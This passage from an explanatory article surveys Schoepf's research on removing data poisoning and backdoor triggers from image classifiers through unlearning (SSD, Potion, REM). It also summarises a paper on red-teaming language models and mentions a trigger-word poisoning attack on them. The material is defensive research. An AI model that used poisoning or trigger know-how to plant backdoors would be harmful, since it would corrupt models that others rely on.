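*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) overgeneralizes when it describes this research as showing that existing methods degrade rapidly below a discovery rate of 80%. This is true of retraining and methods that imitate it on poison triggers, but SSD worked at much lower rates.

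### Potion

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup tried in Potion to keep SSD's advantage while reducing the damage. They changed how the method estimates importance and how it chooses its settings.

SSD averages squared gradients, so a single unusual picture can dominate the result. Suppose nine pictures have a gradient of 1 for some parameter and a tenth has a gradient of 10. The average of the squares is 10.9, although the parameter matters little to nine of the pictures. With a small forget set, such outliers can lead SSD to shrink parameters that have nothing to do with the trigger. The new method uses an estimate that is more resistant to outliers.

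The settings are difficult to choose because the company does not know how many pictures are poisoned. Adaptive SSD, for instance, sets its threshold from the size of the forget set. Its formula would select the top 0.69% of parameters for all 500 poisoned pictures, but about 0.10% for the 50 that the company has found, even though the trigger to remove is the same. The company also cannot rely on accuracy on the retain set, because the undiscovered poisoned pictures in it count as correct when the model gives the attacker's answer.

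Potion's solution is a procedure called Poison Trigger Neutralisation search, which raises the strength of unlearning until accuracy on the known poisoned pictures falls. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the attacker's labels, so a drop suggests that the trigger has stopped working. Stronger unlearning beyond that point would mainly harm the rest of the model. The search doesn't need a clean retain set or an estimate of how much poison remains, and a company can test several strengths in parallel.

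Schoepf and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the data poisoned. The number of poisoned pictures that had been discovered ranged from one to all of them. They measured healing, meaning how often the model gives the correct answer on a poisoned picture. This is a stricter test than whether the model has stopped giving the attacker's answer, because it could still give another wrong one. Their method healed 93.72% of the poison, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for retraining. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

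The smaller loss of accuracy may matter most in practice, since SSD could already remove most of the poison but lost more accuracy than many users would accept. The figure for retraining covers a wide range of discovery rates, including 100%, at which retraining works by design, so it probably healed much less than 40% at low rates. The team also reports that the method works on other types of poison, with a Vision Transformer and on ImageNet.

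### Attacks without a trigger

A result from the same year seems to contradict this. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods and found that none could undo every attack they tried. They gave each method all the poisoned examples, a discovery rate of 100%. Retraining would have solved the problem completely, and they wanted to know whether methods that need less compute could match it. They conclude that current methods offer little benefit over retraining.

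Pawelczyk and colleagues' attacks differ from the white pixels. Their three attacks on image classifiers alter training pictures slightly and leave the labels correct. The first makes the model misclassify particular chosen pictures, and the second lowers its overall accuracy. The third adds different random noise to each poisoned picture. This barely affects the model's performance, but training leaves a trace of the noise in the parameters. The researchers can detect this trace by checking whether the model's gradients for a picture line up with the noise they added to it. After perfect unlearning, the match would be no better than with fresh noise. Only their attack on language models uses a trigger, a word such as "Disney" in the prompt.

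The two teams tested different attacks on image classifiers, so these results do not refute Potion's, but they make it risky to generalise from white pixels to poisoning as a whole. If Goel and colleagues are right about why SSD works, both SSD and Potion depend on damage being confined to a small group of parameters. A fixed pattern tied to one wrong label produces such damage, but there is less reason to expect it from noise that differs from image to image. Random label errors have no common pattern either, and Potion later failed on them.

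## IBM Research, Google DeepMind and current position

Schoepf worked at two technology companies during his doctorate. He first interned in IBM Research's AI security and privacy team, where he worked on automated red teaming, in which software attacks a language model to find its weaknesses. The dates are not public, but the internship led to a paper with 12 IBM researchers in September 2024. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) argue that companies cannot test for every possible attack, so they should start with the most likely and most harmful ones. What counts as harm depends on the product. A shop's chatbot needs tests for abusive language, while a tool that summarises internal documents probably does not. They also think academic studies put too much weight on how often attacks succeed. A company must expect some attacks to succeed, and a contrived attack that always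 works may matter less than a simple one that people are likely to try. Testing also has to continue after release, because models and their instructions keep changing, and cost limits how much a company can test.

Schoepf returned to unlearning as an intern at Google DeepMind. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), written during the internship, introduced an unlearning method for many kinds of corrupted data. It appeared online in May 2025 and at ICLR in 2026. Schoepf is the first author, and his co-authors are Brintrup and five researchers from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Foster, who had co-written all of Schoepf's earlier unlearning papers, is not an author. The dates of this internship are not public either.

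### A map of unlearning tasks

Earlier methods did well on the tasks they were designed for, but nobody could predict how they would do on others. Schoepf and colleagues therefore classified unlearning tasks for corrupted data by discovery rate, which Goel and colleagues had already studied, and by statistical regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common.

Random label errors are at the low end, since a cat labelled "truck" has nothing in common with a frog labelled "ship". A poison trigger is at the high end, because every poisoned picture contains the same pixels and has the same wrong label. Swapping the labels of two classes, such as cats and dogs, falls in between.

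The team suggests measuring regularity with the consistency score, which Mozer helped develop in 2020. To compute it for one corrupted example, a researcher trains many models on random samples of the data that leave this example out. The score is the average probability that these models give the corrupted label. It would be close to one for a picture with a trigger, provided the samples contain enough other poisoned pictures, and close to zero for a cat randomly mislabelled as a truck, because nothing else in the data supports that label. The experiments use only three tasks, one for each level of regularity, so in practice the second axis is more of a ranking than a scale.

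When a company retrains a model from scratch, undiscovered corruption does more harm if it follows a regular pattern. Suppose the company has found 500 of 1,000 corrupted pictures and retrains without them. If the corruption consists of random label errors, retraining fixes the errors from those 500, and the new model learns one wrong answer from each of the other 500, with little harm elsewhere. If the pictures contain a trigger, retraining fixes almost nothing, because the new model learns the trigger from the other 500 and responds to it in all 1,000.

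Schoepf's Potion method works on triggers but fails on random errors, because it relies on a few parameters holding the corruption. Random errors share no pattern, so the network probably stores them in many places. Potion then has to change so much of the network that it ruins the model, which can happen even when the company has found every error.

Example-tied dropout, a training method that Mozer and others proposed in 2023, works on random errors but fails on triggers. Some of the network's neurons process every example, and each example also uses its own fixed, random selection of the other neurons. The shared neurons tend to learn what many pictures have in common, while the others tend to learn the peculiarities of single pictures. After training, the developer switches off the other neurons, which removes many of the random errors. The trigger remains because many pictures share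 it, so the network learns it as it learns wings or wheels.

### How REM works

REM also uses a reserve, but adds it to a model after ordinary training. It first expands the network with randomly initialized neurons.

It then removes the known corruption from the original neurons, using only the forget set. This step adapts negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method from language-model research that trains a model away from chosen answers. Removal stops once the model gives the corrupted label on fewer than 20% of the forget set, a rule adapted from Potion. By this point the model has also lost some general accuracy.

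The third step repairs that damage by training the enlarged network on all the training data, including the corrupted examples it has just forgotten. Each example passes through all the original neurons and a fifth of the new ones. Most examples get a random fifth, but those in the forget set all get the same one, which becomes a channel for the corruption. Training also continues to push the original neurons away from the corrupted labels, so the channel is the easiest place for the network to learn them. With the team's settings, this step amounts to lowering

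2 log(1 + a) − 2 log(1 + b)

where a is the enlarged network's loss on all the training data and b is the loss of the original neurons alone on the forget set, each divided by its value at the start. The first part falls as the enlarged network learns the data. The second part lowers the total when the original neurons fit the corrupted labels badly. Because of the logarithm, each further increase in b counts for less, so training has less to gain from damaging the model further.

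Undiscovered corrupted examples get random selections of new neurons, like clean ones. On average, a random selection contains about a fifth of the channel's neurons, so an undiscovered picture with the trigger activates part of a channel that has already learned the trigger. This probably helps keep the trigger out of the original neurons.

In the last step, REM discards the new neurons, returning the network to its original size. Schoepf and colleagues checked that the corruption moves to the new neurons by running REM on a poisoned model with half the poisoned pictures identified. Before unlearning, the original neurons gave the attacker's answer on 99% of the poisoned pictures. Afterward they did so on about 10%, which is chance with ten classes, while the network with the new neurons switched on had learned the trigger.

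### Results and limits

For the main test, Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, at half its usual size and ran each of the three tasks at ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. They measured healing on the corrupted training pictures and utility, meaning accuracy on clean test pictures. The score multiplies the two, so a method that removes the corruption by destroying the model gets a low one. These are the averages over all tasks and discovery rates:

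| | Healing | Utility | Utility × healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.40 |
| NPO alone | 64.84% | 87.59% | 56.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% | 55.50 |
| Retrained from scratch | 53.61% | 90.46% | 48.52 |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% | 36.16 |
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% | 31.72 |

REM kept as much accuracy as retraining and healed far more of the corruption. When half of the random label errors had been discovered, it healed between 75% and 77% of all the errors in three runs, so it must have healed some undiscovered ones. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, surprised the team by beating both retraining and Potion. Some earlier comparisons had left it out because researchers thought it was too weak.

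Potion's results varied widely around its average score of 36. It did well on both healing and utility in some tests and badly on both in others, which is why that score is well above 26, the product of its average healing and average utility. Potion may still be a good choice for a company that knows it is dealing with a trigger.

It is less clear how much of REM's advantage comes from redirection, its main new idea. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, the score fell only from 73.40 to 69.82. They call redirection essential, and it may matter much more for triggers than this average shows. But most of the improvement over NPO alone seems to come from having any repair step.

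The half-size network also made the task easier, because a smaller network memorises fewer errors. A company would more likely have trained its model at full size. At full size, REM still scored highest, with 59.65, compared with 47.20 for NPO, 40.41 for retraining, 37.13 for Potion and 13.78 for no unlearning, but it healed only about 65% of the corruption.

REM's lead was smaller on other data. With a Vision Transformer trained on photographs of house numbers, REM scored 73.27 and gradient ascent 67.14, while Potion ran out of memory. On Imagenette, a small photograph collection where the team corrupted only 100 images, REM scored 60.98 and Scrub 54.52.

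The paper's subtitle calls REM a step "towards a universal unlearning method", but the team tested it only on image classifiers. They expect it to work on language models because other researchers have used similar reserved neurons in those models to prevent memorisation. They also point out that REM turns each new neuron either on or off for a given example. Softer selections might draw more of the undiscovered corruption into the new neurons. REM has room for improvement, since a version that knew every corrupted example in advance did somewhat better.

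REM also needs the whole training set, and the team allowed it up to a quarter of the original training's passes through the data. SSD requires much less because it uses only the forget set and stored parameter importances.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, take up the idea of regularity but assume that the training data are gone. The company knows only what type of corruption to suspect. It makes a small set of new examples with that corruption and briefly trains the faulty model on them, which makes the fault worse. It then returns to the faulty model and moves every parameter in the opposite direction, by a chosen multiple of the change. If a parameter rose from 0.50 to 0.53 and the multiplier was 2, the corrected value would be 0.44. In their tests, this almost eliminated triggers and recovered much of the accuracy that label errors had cost. The method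 requires the company to guess the type of corruption correctly, whereas REM works from real examples of it.

### Unlearning and untraining

Machine unlearning usually aims to match a model retrained without the forget set, but REM has a different goal. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose separate names for the two goals. Untraining removes the influence of the examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes everything the model learned from training data of the same kind, including examples nobody has identified.

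A company that deletes one user's photos wants untraining, and it can judge the result against a model retrained without those photos. If a company has found only 50 of 500 poisoned pictures, it wants unlearning and should compare its model with one that never saw any of the 500.

Untraining may require no change to the model. If the forget set consists of ten ordinary cat pictures, a model retrained without them will probably still recognise those cats, because it has seen thousands of others. Using the same ten pictures to unlearn cats would mean removing the model's ability to recognise any cat.

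The distinction also affects how researchers should test their methods. A membership inference attack on the forget set is a suitable test for untraining, but a model could pass that test on the 50 known pictures and still respond to the trigger. Triantafillou and colleagues consider the objection that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that it is unclear whether these terms refer to what a method receives or to what it achieves.

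A later paper classifies both Potion and REM as unlearning. It credits REM with starting the study of how regularity affects a method's ability to remove a whole corruption when only part of it is known. This judgement is not independent, because Triantafillou, Mozer and Georgios Kaissis are authors of both the REM paper and the later one. Schoepf is not an author of the later paper. Random label errors fit the scheme less neatly than triggers do, because a company can infer almost nothing about the errors it has missed from those it has found.

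The field has not settled on these names. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose almost the reverse for research on language models, reserving "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Both groups agree that researchers have used one term for different goals.

### Latest documented position

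Schoepf gives a practical and a scientific reason for working on unlearning. Unlearning can remove data that infringe privacy or copyright, or that are erroneous, poisoned or outdated, without retraining the whole model. It also helps researchers understand how and where models store information. REM serves the scientific purpose more directly than his earlier methods, because its map is based partly on a hypothesis about where networks store different kinds of error.

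In January 2026, Schoepf described himself as a final-year PhD candidate at Cambridge and a part-time Student Researcher at Google DeepMind. He also mentioned work on language-model agents for research and hackathons, and said he was open to career opportunities. It is unclear whether the part-time post continued the internship that produced REM or was separate.

The Institute for Manufacturing still listed him as a PhD candidate in July 2026, although a profile can stay unchanged after a student finishes. Searches in early December 2026 found no record of a completed thesis, a newer post or a change of affiliation.
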